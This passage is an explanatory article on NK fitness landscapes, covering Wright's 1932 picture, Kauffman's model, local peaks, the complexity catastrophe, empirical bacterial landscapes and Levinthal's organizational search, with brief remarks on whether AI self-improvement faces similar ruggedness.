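# NK fitness landscapes: organizational search, local peaks, and whether AI self-improvement faces the same ruggedness

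## Fitness landscapes and how the NK model builds them

A fitness landscape represents a search problem as a set of possible designs, a score for each, and a rule for which designs are one step apart. The name comes from picturing scores as heights and differences between designs as distances, so that a searcher who accepts only improvements is like a walker who only goes uphill. Biologists invented the picture to think about evolution, where the designs are combinations of genes. Economists, computer scientists, physicists and organizational researchers have since borrowed it.

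The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues published in the late 1980s, generates such landscapes. N is the number of choices that make up a design, and K is the number of other choices that affect each choice's contribution to the score. When K is zero, the landscape is a single smooth hill. As K rises, the hill breaks up into many peaks, and a walker who only goes uphill may stop on one far below the highest.

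A configuration is one complete setting of all the choices, usually written as a string of 0s and 1s, and its fitness is its score. Two configurations are neighbours if they differ in a single choice. Local search tries neighbours and moves only to a better one, so it ends at a local peak, a configuration better than all its neighbours. The global peak is the best configuration of all, but a searcher who knows only the neighbours cannot tell whether a local peak is the global one. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which local search ends there. A landscape is more rugged when it has more local peaks and the fitness of neighbours is less correlated.

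### Wright's picture of 1932

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, drew the first landscape of this kind for a congress of geneticists in 1932. According to *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci 2008), the congress organizer, Wright's mentor E. M. East, wanted pictures because he doubted that biologists would follow the mathematics. Geneticists knew of some 400 mutations in the fruit fly and guessed that higher organisms had a thousand genes or more. From these figures, Wright calculated that there were far more possible gene combinations than particles in the universe. A species therefore occupies a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and Wright wanted to know how evolution can reach the rest.

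Wright's first drawings show combinations of genes as the corners of geometric figures, with an edge between any two that differ by one gene. The largest has 32 corners, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. This is the space of the NK model for N = 5. Wright admitted that a faithful drawing for a real species would take about 9,000 dimensions, and he then replaced the corners and edges with a two-dimensional contour map.

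He used that map to describe the problem that has occupied the field since. He wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie across valleys, and selection does not take a species downhill. He proposed that a species could cross a valley if it were split into small, partly isolated groups. Chance moves some groups off their peak, and one comes within reach of a higher peak and climbs it. Selection between groups then spreads its genes through the species. More than seventy years later, biologists were still arguing about how often this happens.

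Pigliucci thinks the landscape metaphor is deeply flawed. Nobody knows how to arrange genotypes on a flat map so that each is next to exactly those that differ from it by one gene, and without such an arrangement the map's hills and valleys have no clear meaning. Later theorists have added that a space with thousands of dimensions may contain uphill paths from an apparent peak that a flat map cannot show. Pigliucci also doubts that being on a low peak is a problem for a species, since selection may only remove the unfit. It is still a problem for a designer who wants the best design available.

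The complaint about the drawing applies to the contour map but not to the 32-cornered figure, which shows the neighbours of every combination explicitly. To find out whether a combination is a peak, one compares it with its finite list of neighbours. The NK model keeps the corners and edges and doesn't need the map. The question about detours remains open, but it becomes a matter of calculating how often a combination with so many neighbours has none better than itself.

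### When the parts affect one another

Wright expected many peaks because genes interact. The effect of changing one gene depends on which variants of other genes are present, which biologists call epistasis. He could not say how rugged a landscape a given amount of interaction would produce. Adami points out in *Tripping the Walks Fantastic* that the theory of the 1930s also described how the frequencies of existing genes change but could not account for where new variants come from.

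Kauffman and the ecologist Simon Levin took up the question in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (1987). They treated evolution as one instance of a wider problem, in which many parts must work together but the requirements of one part conflict with those of another. Their clearest example, from physics, is four small magnets at the corners of a square, each able to point up or down. A coupling between each adjacent pair favors either pointing the same way or pointing in opposite ways. If all four couplings favor pointing the same way, the magnets can all point up and satisfy every coupling. If three favor pointing the same way and one favors pointing in opposite ways, no arrangement satisfies all four. Physicists call such a loop frustrated. A large lattice with random couplings contains very many frustrated loops, so it has a great number of arrangements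 that no single flip can improve.

Kauffman and Levin also took care to define what counts as a step. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route that visits N cities and returns home. If a step swaps two cities in the order, each route has N(N − 1)/2 neighbours. If a step rearranges four cities, the possible routes are the same but each has different neighbours, so a local peak under one kind of step might not be one under the other. The landscape therefore depends on which steps the searcher can take as well as on the problem. They remarked that their theory extends beyond biology towards optimization in general.

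Organizational researchers adopted the idea because firms usually change only a few practices at a time, and the value of one change can depend on another. A new pay scheme, for example, may be worth having only alongside a new way of organizing the work. According to *Human search in a fitness landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019), Daniel Levinthal brought the NK model into social science with his 1997 paper *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. In Levinthal's paper, the peak an organization reaches depends on the form it had at its founding. An AI system that edits its own code or instructions, tests the result and keeps the edits that score better is also searching a space of designs. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself in ways that also raise its ability to improve itself further. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds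 up until capability rises extremely fast. If the space of AI designs is rugged, a system that improves by small accepted changes could get stuck on a local peak while much better designs exist. Ruggedness may not be much of an obstacle if the space is fairly smooth or the system has other ways of moving through it.

### Building a landscape

Kauffman and Levin worked out the statistics of the extreme case, a landscape with no correlation between neighbours. Kauffman and colleagues introduced the NK family in 1988 to model landscapes between that extreme and the single hill. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes the construction in full, and *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) restates it for computer scientists.

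The NK model has N choices, each with two options, 0 and 1. This allows 2^N configurations, which is 8 for three choices and about a million for twenty. K other choices affect each choice, and K can be anything from 0 to N − 1.

Each choice then gets a table with one row for every combination of its own setting and the settings of the K choices that affect it. With K + 1 binary settings, the table has 2^(K+1) rows, which is two if K = 0, four if K = 1 and eight if K = 2. Each row holds a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the numbers in other tables.

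To score a configuration, go to the table of choice 1, find the row that matches the current settings, and read off the number. This is the contribution of choice 1, or c₁. Do the same for every other choice. The fitness of the configuration x is the mean of the contributions:

F(x) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The modeller fills the tables with random numbers once, and from then on the same configuration always has the same fitness. Because the numbers are random, any single landscape is of little interest, so researchers generate many with the same N and K and study what they have in common. The tables contain N × 2^(K+1) numbers in all, so they grow quickly as K rises. Altenberg calculates that a model with 32 choices and K = 22 needs a gigabyte of storage.

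The tables are filled at random because the real effects are unknown. Kauffman and Weinberger assumed that the effects of many interacting parts are so tangled that random draws reproduce their statistics, though not the effect of any particular part. They compared this with statistical mechanics, where physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. The model is closely related to spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials full of frustrated loops like the one above.

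Kauffman and Weinberger applied the NK model to the immune system. During an infection, antibodies come to bind the invader more tightly through a series of mutations, typically six to eight. Uphill walks in the NK model get shorter as K rises, and they found that walks of that length require K to be about 40, which would mean that some forty other sites affect the contribution of each site in the relevant part of the antibody. With K at that value, the model also predicts that only 1 or 2 per cent of the possible single mutations improve the starting antibody, which they judged to be in qualitative agreement with experiment. Nobody had measured K, and they chose its value to match the length of the walk, so that match is not evidence for the model. The support comes from the other predictions, which are less precise.

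### One hill, or no pattern at all

When K = 0, each table has two rows, one for 0 and one for 1, and one of the two numbers is higher. Switching a choice from its worse option to its better one raises that contribution and leaves the others unchanged, so fitness rises. Any configuration with a choice on its worse option therefore has a better neighbour, so the only peak is the configuration with every choice on its better option. Local search reaches this peak from any starting point. A random start has about half its choices on the worse option, so the climb takes about N/2 steps. Each step changes fitness by at most 1/N, because it changes only one of the N contributions being averaged.

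When K = N − 1, every choice affects the contribution of every other. Changing any one choice moves every table to a different row, so all N contributions take new values unrelated to the old ones. A neighbour's fitness is then a fresh average of N random numbers, and even an excellent configuration gives no hint about how good its neighbours are. Altenberg likens each contribution to a house of cards that collapses when one card is pulled out and has to be rebuilt from scratch. The good configurations are scattered across the landscape, which has a great many local peaks.

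Between the extremes, changing one choice alters its own contribution and those of the choices that depend on it, K + 1 on average. The expected correlation between the fitness of neighbours is the share of contributions that stay the same, 1 − (K + 1)/N. A general formula that Altenberg reports for random interaction patterns gives the same value for a single step. With N = 20, the correlation is 0.95 at K = 0, 0.75 at K = 4 and zero at K = 19.

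Conflict between the choices causes the extra peaks. A change may raise a choice's own contribution and lower that of a choice which depends on it, and an option that was best for one setting of the others may be the wrong one after the others change. Kauffman and Weinberger give a small case with N = 3 and K = 2, where every choice affects every other. Its eight configurations have these values:

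| Configuration | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.70 |

There are two peaks, 100 with fitness 0.83 and 111 with fitness 0.70. A walker who reaches 111 has three neighbours, with fitness 0.53, 0.40 and 0.63, and all are worse. The better peak is two changes away, and the first change on either route lowers fitness.

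### Same K, different wiring

K sets how many other choices each choice depends on, but not which ones. Kauffman tried two patterns. In the adjacent pattern, the choices are arranged in a ring and each depends on the K nearest to it. In the random pattern, each depends on K others chosen at random.

Uphill walks reach similar fitness under adjacent and random wiring. Kauffman and Weinberger ran such walks on 100 landscapes of each type. With N = 96 and K = 8, the walks ended at a mean fitness of 0.68 with adjacent wiring and 0.71 with random wiring. Kauffman and Weinberger concluded that the structure of the landscape hardly depends on the wiring. That is fair for the final fitness, but the walks were about a quarter longer with random wiring (34.7 steps against 27.7).

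The wiring pattern matters greatly for finding the global peak. In the adjacent pattern, distant choices affect each other only through the choices between them, so dynamic programming can work its way round the ring and carry forward only the best partial answers. Altenberg reports that Edward Weinberger proved this finds the best configuration in a number of steps proportional to 2^K × N. For N = 96 and K = 8, that product is under 25,000, while there are 2^96 configurations. With random wiring, the problem is NP-complete from K = 2 upwards, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows reasonably with N. Two landscapes can therefore have the same N and K and look alike to a hill climber, although the best design is easy to compute in one and probably out of reach in the other. The climber only compares neighbours, so it never uses knowledge of which choices interact.

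The wiring can also be modular. A module is a group of choices that depend strongly on one another and weakly on the rest. In the simplest version, which Altenberg credits to Perelson and Macken, the modules do not affect each other at all. Take nine choices in three modules of three, so that K = 2. The fitness of the whole is the average of three separate small landscapes, and a searcher who knows the module boundaries can find the best setting of each module by checking 8 settings per module, 24 in all, instead of 512 configurations. A searcher who changes one choice at a time can still get stuck inside each module. If every module has two local peaks, the whole landscape has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Altenberg observes that swapping whole modules between designs amounts to a search on a smooth landscape.

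### A firm with three choices

Suppose a manufacturer has three choices. Its machines can be dedicated to one product (0) or easy to reprogram (1). Its workers can have narrow jobs (0) or broad training (1). Its catalogue can offer a few standard products (0) or many varieties (1). The configuration 000 is mass production and 111 is flexible production. The choices form a ring in which the value of each also depends on one other (K = 1): the machines on the workers, the workers' training on the catalogue, and the catalogue on the machines.

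Each choice contributes 0.6 if it and the next choice in the ring are both 0, and 0.8 if both are 1. A choice at 0 followed by a 1 contributes 0.3, and a choice at 1 followed by a 0 contributes 0.2. All three choices share this table to keep the example simple, but the NK model would give each choice its own table of four random numbers.

| Configuration | Contributions of machines, workers, catalogue | Fitness | Better neighbours |
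|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | none |
| 100 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.37 | 000, 110, 101 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.37 | 000, 110, 011 |
| 001 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.37 | 000, 101, 011 |
| 110 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.43 | 111 |
| 101 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.43 | 111 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.43 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | none |

Both 000 and 111 are local peaks, and 111 is the global one. A mass producer at 000 might buy reprogrammable machines and change nothing else. Its workers know one task each, so the new machines contribute 0.2 where the old ones contributed 0.6. The machines are also wasted on its standard catalogue, whose contribution drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Fitness falls from 0.60 to 0.37. Retraining the workers raises it only to 0.43, and the firm ends up better off than it began only after it also changes its catalogue. A manager who judges each change by its immediate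 result will reverse the purchase, because the purchase alone does lower fitness.

Where a firm ends up depends on where it starts and how it chooses among improvements. If all eight configurations are equally likely starting points, the firm starts at 000 with probability 1/8 and stays there. With probability 3/8 it starts with a single 1, where all three neighbours are better. A firm that picks an improving step at random then moves to 000 with probability 1/3. Otherwise it moves to a configuration with two 1s, where the only improving step leads to 111. Its chance of ending at 000, as a mass producer, is 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4. A firm that always takes the best available step moves from a single 1 to 000 every time, because fitness there is 0.60, compared with 0.43 at the other two neighbours. Its chance is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2. The basin of attraction of 000 contains four configurations for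 this firm. For the firm that steps at random, the basins overlap, because a start with a single 1 can lead to either peak.

The more diligent firm does worse on this landscape, with a mean final fitness of 0.70 against 0.75, but this is not a general rule. Kauffman and Weinberger's example has peaks at 0.83 and 0.70. There, a walker who always takes the best step reaches the higher peak from five of the eight starting points, while one who takes random improving steps reaches it a third of the time.

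The outcome also depends on how many practices the firm can change at once. Suppose it can change up to two. Mass production (000) is still a local peak, since every configuration within two changes of it scores 0.43 or less. The firm that takes the best step now reaches 111 from every start except 000, so its chance of ending as a mass producer falls from one half to one eighth. For the firm that takes any improving step at random, that chance rises from one quarter to one half, because configurations with two 1s, which used to lead only to 111, can now also lead to 000. The table entries are the same but the outcomes differ, which illustrates Altenberg's point that a change of move in effect defines a new landscape. This matters for self-improving systems in particular, since a system that becomes better at proposing changes to itself also alters which designs are one step away.

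### What K leaves out

Because K is a single adjustable number, many social scientists have used it, or its ratio to N, to measure how hard a problem is. Vuculescu and colleagues object that K counts interactions without regard to whether they help or hurt, and that it doesn't capture hierarchy, in which small groups of choices form larger groups that interact in turn. They think most real innovation problems have this structure. Such problems are often deceptive, meaning that most of the slopes lead away from the best design.

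The NK model also leaves out neutrality, meaning changes that don't affect fitness. Because the fitness values in its tables are random, two neighbours almost never have exactly the same fitness, so almost every step goes up or down. Many real changes make no difference, as studies of molecular evolution have found for most mutations. A series of such changes can take a searcher from an apparent peak, without losing fitness, to a place where it can climb again. Simulations cited by Vuculescu and colleagues suggest that neutrality helps search on rugged landscapes and only slows it on smooth ones. Even a good estimate of K for a real design problem would therefore not be enough to tell whether small improvements run out.

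Other measures also have gaps. One such measure is the correlation, across all configurations, between fitness and distance from the global peak. A strongly negative value means that fitness rises towards the best design, and researchers who use the measure class a problem as straightforward when the value is −0.15 or lower. NK landscapes with K up to 3 generally fall in that class. The three-choice firm's landscape does too, with a value of about −0.41, yet half of the firms that always take the best step end up on its lower peak.

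Kauffman and Levin warned in 1987 that treating a fitness landscape as fixed is a simplification, and the basic NK model shares it because its fitness tables never change. In reality, the environment changes, and an organism's fitness depends on what the organisms around it are doing, as a firm's profits depend on its rivals. Kauffman later relaxed the assumption of a fixed landscape by letting the genes of one species enter the fitness tables of another. Each step by one species then reshapes its neighbours' landscapes, so a configuration that was a peak can stop being one even if it hasn't changed.

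## How many local peaks there are and whether they trap a climber

With three choices, one can find every peak by comparing each of the eight configurations with its neighbours. A hundred choices give about 10^30 configurations, too many to check, so counting the peaks requires a mathematical argument. Kauffman and Levin worked one out for landscapes where neighbours have unrelated fitness, which the NK model produces when K = N − 1.

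### Counting peaks by rank

A configuration and its N neighbours have unrelated scores, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest. The configuration is therefore a peak with probability 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of peaks among all 2^N configurations is 2^N/(N + 1). For N = 10 that is 1,024/11, or about 93. The argument uses only the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't matter what distribution they come from.

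Larger steps remove many peaks. If a searcher can change up to two of 10 choices at once, each configuration has 10 neighbours one change away and 45 two changes away, and it must beat all 55 to be a peak. The expected number of peaks drops to 1,024/56, or about 18. With 20 choices and the same step size, however, the expected number is nearly 5,000. Kauffman and Levin concluded that for any small, fixed step size the number of peaks rises almost exponentially with N.

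Most of these peaks are good configurations. A configuration that outranks a fraction r of all the others beats any single neighbour with probability r, and all N neighbours with probability r^N. With N = 10, a configuration in the middle of the ranking has about a one in a thousand chance of being a peak. The chance is about a third at the 90th percentile and nine in ten at the 99th. The average peak outranks 11/12 of all configurations, about 92 per cent. Whether that is good enough for a climber depends on how much better the remaining 8 per cent are, which can't be determined from ranks.

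### How long a climb lasts

Suppose a climber starts at the worst configuration and moves each time to a better neighbour picked at random. All the neighbours are better at first, and their ranks are spread evenly, so the first step leads on average halfway up the ranking. Each later step covers on average half of the remaining distance, which halves the number of better neighbours again, so none are left after about log₂ N steps. That is about 3 steps for N = 10 and about 10 for N = 1,000. Kauffman and Levin calculated that most walks end within a step or two of this figure, which is a slight overestimate because it ignores variation around the average.

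The halving also makes each improvement harder to find than the last. A climber who tries neighbours in random order needs about two trials when half of them are better, four when a quarter are, and eight when an eighth are. Progress therefore slows well before it stops. With long jumps, which change many choices at once, the number of trials needed also doubles after each improvement, but the climber never runs out of better configurations to find.

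A climber who always takes the best available step stops even sooner. The best of N neighbours outranks all but about 1/N of the landscape and has a 37 per cent chance of being a peak. If it isn't one, the second step has about a 60 per cent chance of reaching a peak, and the third, if needed, about 80 per cent. These walks average less than two steps however large N is, which Kauffman and Levin called surprising. A shorter walk doesn't mean less work, because this climber has to test every neighbour before each move.

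Short walks also mean that a climber can reach only a small fraction of the peaks. For chains of 64 amino acids, each of 20 possible types, Kauffman and Levin's deliberately generous upper bound is that typical walks from the worst starting chain can reach fewer than 10^20 of the landscape's roughly 10^80 peaks.

### Landscapes with some correlation

Most design problems lie between this extreme and the single hill. Kauffman and Levin saw no universal theory for these cases, so researchers generate landscapes and count the peaks. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2016) reports 296 peaks among the 65,536 configurations of one NK landscape, with N = 16 and K = 5, used to study how groups search. The formula gives about 3,855 peaks for a landscape of that size if neighbouring configurations had unrelated fitness values.

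The average peak on that landscape is 81% as fit as the global peak, and the average configuration is 60% as fit. A climber who stops at an average peak has therefore closed about half of the fitness gap between an average configuration and the best one. These figures come from a single landscape, and another draw of the fitness tables would give different ones. The average for peaks also weights every peak equally, although some peaks attract many more climbers than others.

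When each choice affects only some of the others, high peaks can lie close together and attract more climbers than low ones. Suppose a company has three divisions that don't affect one another, each with the three choices and the fitness table of the manufacturer described earlier. The company has nine choices, and its fitness is the mean of its divisions' fitness. Each division has a lower peak at 0.60 and a higher one at 0.80, so the company has eight peaks. If it starts at random and takes random improving steps, each division ends on its higher peak with probability 3/4.

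| Divisions on their higher peak | Peaks of this kind | Fitness | Choices that differ from the global peak | Chance of ending at each such peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 6 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 9 | 2% |

The next-best peaks are three changes away from the global peak, and the lowest peak is as far from it as possible, because good peaks share the good settings of most divisions. A climber's chances of reaching the good settings multiply across divisions, so 27 times as many climbers end up at the global peak as at the lowest one. A company on a fairly high peak has good reason to look for a better one nearby. This reason weakens as more choices affect one another, and at K = N − 1 the distance between two peaks is unrelated to their heights.

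### The complexity catastrophe

In the same 1987 paper, Kauffman and Levin reported a limit they called new and surprising. For a wide class of systems, the peaks that climbers can reach get closer to the average configuration as the system becomes more complex. This became known as the complexity catastrophe. Reia and Fontanari state its extreme form, in which the peaks of a very large system are no better than a randomly chosen configuration. In the NK model, this happens when K grows along with N.

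The simplest case to calculate is K = N − 1, where each configuration's fitness is the mean of N independent random numbers between 0 and 1. These means average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.29/√N. A peak is the best of N + 1 such means, its own and those of its N neighbors. The best is typically 1.6 standard deviations above average when N = 10 and 3.2 when N = 1,000. But the standard deviation at N = 1,000 is a tenth as large, so the peak's lead over the average shrinks to about a fifth.

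| N | Average peak | Global peak | Average peak if each configuration gets one random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.999 |

Large systems still have excellent designs, since the global peak stays near 0.8, but climbing ends far below them. The average local peak achieves half of the possible gain over a random configuration at N = 10, and less than a tenth at N = 1,000.

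The last column of the table is the basis of an objection. Suppose each configuration gets a single random score between 0 and 1, with no averaging over parts. The expected number of peaks and the behaviour of climbers stay the same, because both depend only on ranks, but the average peak now gets better as N grows. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, note that in the model with direct scores, the more neighbours a configuration has, the less likely a poor one is to be a peak. The catastrophe therefore comes from the averaging, not from ruggedness alone.

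This objection narrows the result but doesn't remove it. Many designs perform roughly like an average over their parts, because a machine with a thousand parts rarely has good luck with all of them. Adding up the contributions instead of averaging them multiplies every fitness by N, so a climber still achieves the same share of the possible gain. The objection is stronger for designs whose success depends on one or two parts.

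The catastrophe also occurs only if K grows along with N. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with N = 96 and K = 8, climbers reached a mean fitness of about 0.7, well above the 0.57 of the average peak in a fully connected system of about the same size. A designer who adds parts but limits how many others each one affects can largely avoid the problem.

### Ruggedness is not the same as being trapped

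Counting peaks isn't enough to tell whether climbers get trapped. Srivastava and colleagues separate ruggedness, the prevalence of peaks, from navigability, the probability that an uphill path to the global peak exists from a random starting point. Navigability doesn't measure whether a climber would take that path. On the manufacturer's landscape, an uphill path to the global peak exists from seven of the eight configurations, but a firm that always takes the best step reaches it only half the time.

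A climber can get around some apparent traps. Two changes conflict most strongly when each lowers fitness alone but both together raise it, which biologists call reciprocal sign epistasis. The two changes that separate the peaks in Kauffman and Weinberger's small example conflict in this way. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) reviews proofs that a landscape can't have several peaks without at least one such pair.

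One such pair doesn't guarantee a second peak, because a third choice may open a detour. The climber changes the third choice, makes the other two changes, and then changes the third choice back, with every step going uphill. High-dimensional landscapes may therefore have routes that Wright's contour map can't show. We would have to measure real landscapes to know whether they have enough of these routes to keep climbers from getting trapped.

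The best-known measurement comes from Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They made nearly every possible version of a nine-letter stretch of the gene, more than 260,000 in all, and measured how well bacteria with each version grew in the drug.

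The study found 514 peaks among 135,178 versions. Each version has 27 neighbours, because each of the nine letters can change to three others, so the rank argument would give at least 4,800 peaks if the scores were unrelated. Many uphill paths led to the highest peaks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), about three quarters of the strains had a feasible route to antibiotic resistance.

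Most strains in the landscape are also nonviable. *How far can you go?*, a review of enzyme landscapes, puts the number of viable strains at 17,774, or 6.8 per cent. It also describes a separate study of this enzyme, in which D'Costa and colleagues found that mutations interact extensively and that most starting sequences could reach the global peak.

Later measurements are less encouraging. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that switch many genes up or down by binding to short stretches of DNA. They varied eight letters of each binding site, placed the site next to a gene for a fluorescent protein, and measured how much the regulator reduced the fluorescence. After discarding unreliable data, they had 32,000 to 43,000 of the 65,536 possible sites for each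 regulator.

The three landscapes have 2,154, 2,312 and 2,453 peaks. When the team shuffled the measured strengths at random among the same sites, the average counts were 2,308, 2,405 and 2,373, so by peak count the real landscapes are about as rugged as random ones. Only 61, 172 and 199 of the peaks are "high peaks", meaning they are stronger than the natural binding site that the team used as its reference. High peaks have larger basins than low peaks. For CRP, the average high peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 9,500 sites, compared with about 5,700 for the average low peak. The high peaks lie about as far apart as sites picked at random.

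Westmann and colleagues simulated evolution with 1,000 walks from each of 15,000 starting sites. Only 10, 15 and 13 per cent of the walks ended on a high peak, and the great majority got stuck on low ones. The share that ended on a high peak was still almost three times that on the shuffled landscapes, so the real landscapes have some structure that helps. The average starting site has uphill paths to about 30 per cent of the high peaks, yet only 23 to 29 per cent of starting sites had even one walk that reached a high peak. The successful walks took about three steps, in line with the short climbs that Kauffman and Levin predicted.

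The simulations also support Wright's idea that chance can carry a small population off a low peak. With only 100 individuals, the share that reached a high peak rose to between 18 and 21 per cent. Always taking the best step made reaching a high peak slightly less likely.

Missing data probably exaggerates the peak count, because a site looks like a peak when all its better neighbours are missing. If the CRP map were complete, each site would have 24 neighbours, and shuffled scores would make one site in 25 a peak. On the incomplete map, they make one in 14 a peak. The comparison with shuffled landscapes is still fair, because they have the same gaps. Another limit is that the team measured how strongly a site regulates a gene, and stronger regulation doesn't always benefit a bacterium.

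Two landscapes that biologists call rugged differ greatly in how often a climber can do well. The share is three quarters on one and roughly a quarter on the other, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the first counts routes to antibiotic resistance and the second counts arrivals at sites stronger than a natural one. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review this literature in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* and conclude that biological landscapes are often "rugged yet navigable". They suggest that because different populations end on different peaks, ruggedness may make evolution less predictable without trapping it. Papkou and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the enzyme.

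That is a fair summary of the enzyme, but it is generous for the three regulators, where 85 to 90 per cent of walks ended on low peaks. The evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Andreas Wagner co-wrote both measurement papers, and Cauã Westmann co-wrote the regulator paper and the review. Li and colleagues warn that laboratory scores stand in for fitness only under the test conditions, and that peaks shift when the drug dose or temperature changes.

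Theory suggests one reason why some landscapes are easier to climb than others. Srivastava and colleagues treat each group of configurations connected by neutral changes as a single large configuration. If a group borders m different outcomes, and the fitness of each outcome is random, the group is a peak with probability 1/(m + 1), by the same argument as before. A group bordering 99 different outcomes is therefore a peak only once in a hundred times, however few neighbours each member has. This rule predicted the number of peaks very well in their simulations on nine such maps. Maps whose groups border few different outcomes were unlikely to be navigable.

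### Climbs that never reach a peak

All of this assumes, as Wright did in 1932, that a climber reaches some peak fairly quickly. A climb on a finite landscape has to end, since fitness rises at every step and no configuration repeats. But Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, proved that even a local peak can take too long to reach.

Kaznatcheev's proof starts from weighted 2-SAT, a puzzle known to be hard. Each requirement in the puzzle involves two yes-or-no variables and has a penalty for breaking it. A player flips one variable at a time to reduce the total penalty. He turned each requirement into an extra choice in an NK landscape and made that choice's contribution depend on the requirement's two variables, so K = 2 is enough. Every uphill walk on the landscape then matches a walk in the puzzle. Some instances of the puzzle have starting points from which every improving sequence is exponentially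 long, so some NK landscapes do too. From those points, a climber can't reach a peak in reasonable time, whichever uphill steps it takes.

A second conclusion assumes that some problems in a class called PLS have no fast solution, which computer scientists generally accept but have not proved. In PLS problems, one can quickly check whether a solution has a better neighbour. Finding a local peak on an NK landscape with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in the class, so if the assumption holds, no feasible procedure can find one on every such landscape. The limit applies to populations that recombine their genes, mutate heavily or drift by chance, and to methods not yet invented.

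Smoother landscapes can also be slow to climb. Kaznatcheev showed in 2013 that on some landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal conflicts, a climber who takes random improving steps needs a number of steps that grows faster than any power of N, even though every configuration has a path of fewer than N steps to the peak.

In 2019 he gave a construction for climbers who always take the best step. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) restates it. The construction starts with a landscape without reciprocal conflicts on which the climb takes k steps, and adds two choices. The climber finishes the old climb, sets the two new choices, and then has to repeat the old climb because the best settings have changed. The new landscape still has only one peak, but reaching it takes 2(k + 1) steps. When the construction is repeated,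 the climb takes 2 steps with two choices, 6 with four, and 2,046 with twenty. With 100 choices it takes about 2 × 10^15 steps, or about 70 million years at one step per second.

*New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, the University of Oxford's notice of the 2019 article, compares such landscapes to a maze rather than a mountain, in which evolution can keep improving indefinitely because it never reaches a peak. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues had found related limits for populations searching for a new biological function in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). On many landscapes, the time these populations need grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even when broad slopes lead towards the target.

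These are worst cases, which require fitness tables built in a particular way. On ordinary random landscapes, climbs are short, as they were in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations. Kaznatcheev chose the worst case deliberately because he found no sound reason to believe that nature fills in the tables at random. That is a good argument against trusting the random tables, but it doesn't show that hard ones are common. How often real design problems are hard in this way is an open question.

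A stall therefore doesn't show that a search has reached a peak. Gains usually shrink as a system improves, in experiments as well as in theory, and the curve flattens in the same way whether a search has no better neighbours left or has some but rarely finds them. The antibodies in the previous section, for example, acquired six to eight mutations. Kauffman and Levin took this as a rough match for the walk to a peak on an uncorrelated landscape, which lasts at most ten steps when there are about 1,000 possible mutations. But Kaznatcheev points out that nobody had tested every single-mutation variant of the final antibodies to check that none was better. Better mutations may have remained, with gains too small for them to spread before the infection ended. If so, the length of the walk is weak evidence about K, which Kauffman and Weinberger estimated from it.

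A searcher stalled at a local peak gains nothing by testing the same kinds of change faster, and needs larger steps or another starting point. On a long climb, faster testing still helps, although a searcher who always takes the best step may be missing a much shorter route. To find out which case applies, the searcher has to test all the neighbours of the current design, which takes N tests when each choice has two options and far more when a single step can be any edit to a long text or program.

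## Levinthal's model of organizations that adapt and stall

An organization that stops on a low peak gets a mediocre score and may be driven out by competitors. Daniel Levinthal, a management scholar at the Wharton School, modelled both problems in his 1997 paper *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, in which a population of organizations searches one NK landscape while selection removes the weaker ones.

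Researchers at the time had two explanations for why the mix of organizations in an industry changes. In one, organizations learn and adapt. In the other, known as population ecology, they are mostly inert, and the mix changes because some kinds fail more often than others. Levinthal's model includes both processes, and its most interesting results come from combining them.

### A hundred organizations on one landscape

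A configuration in the model is an organization's form, meaning its settings on N attributes. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007), a later paper that uses the same kind of model, gives the example of a maker of portable music players that has to choose between flash memory and a disk drive. Another attribute might be whether to sell to consumers or businesses. Levinthal calls organizations tightly coupled when their attributes interact strongly (high K) and loosely coupled when they interact weakly (low K).

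An organization can change its form by local search, or by a long jump if it finds a better form further away. Management writers call such a wholesale change a reorientation.

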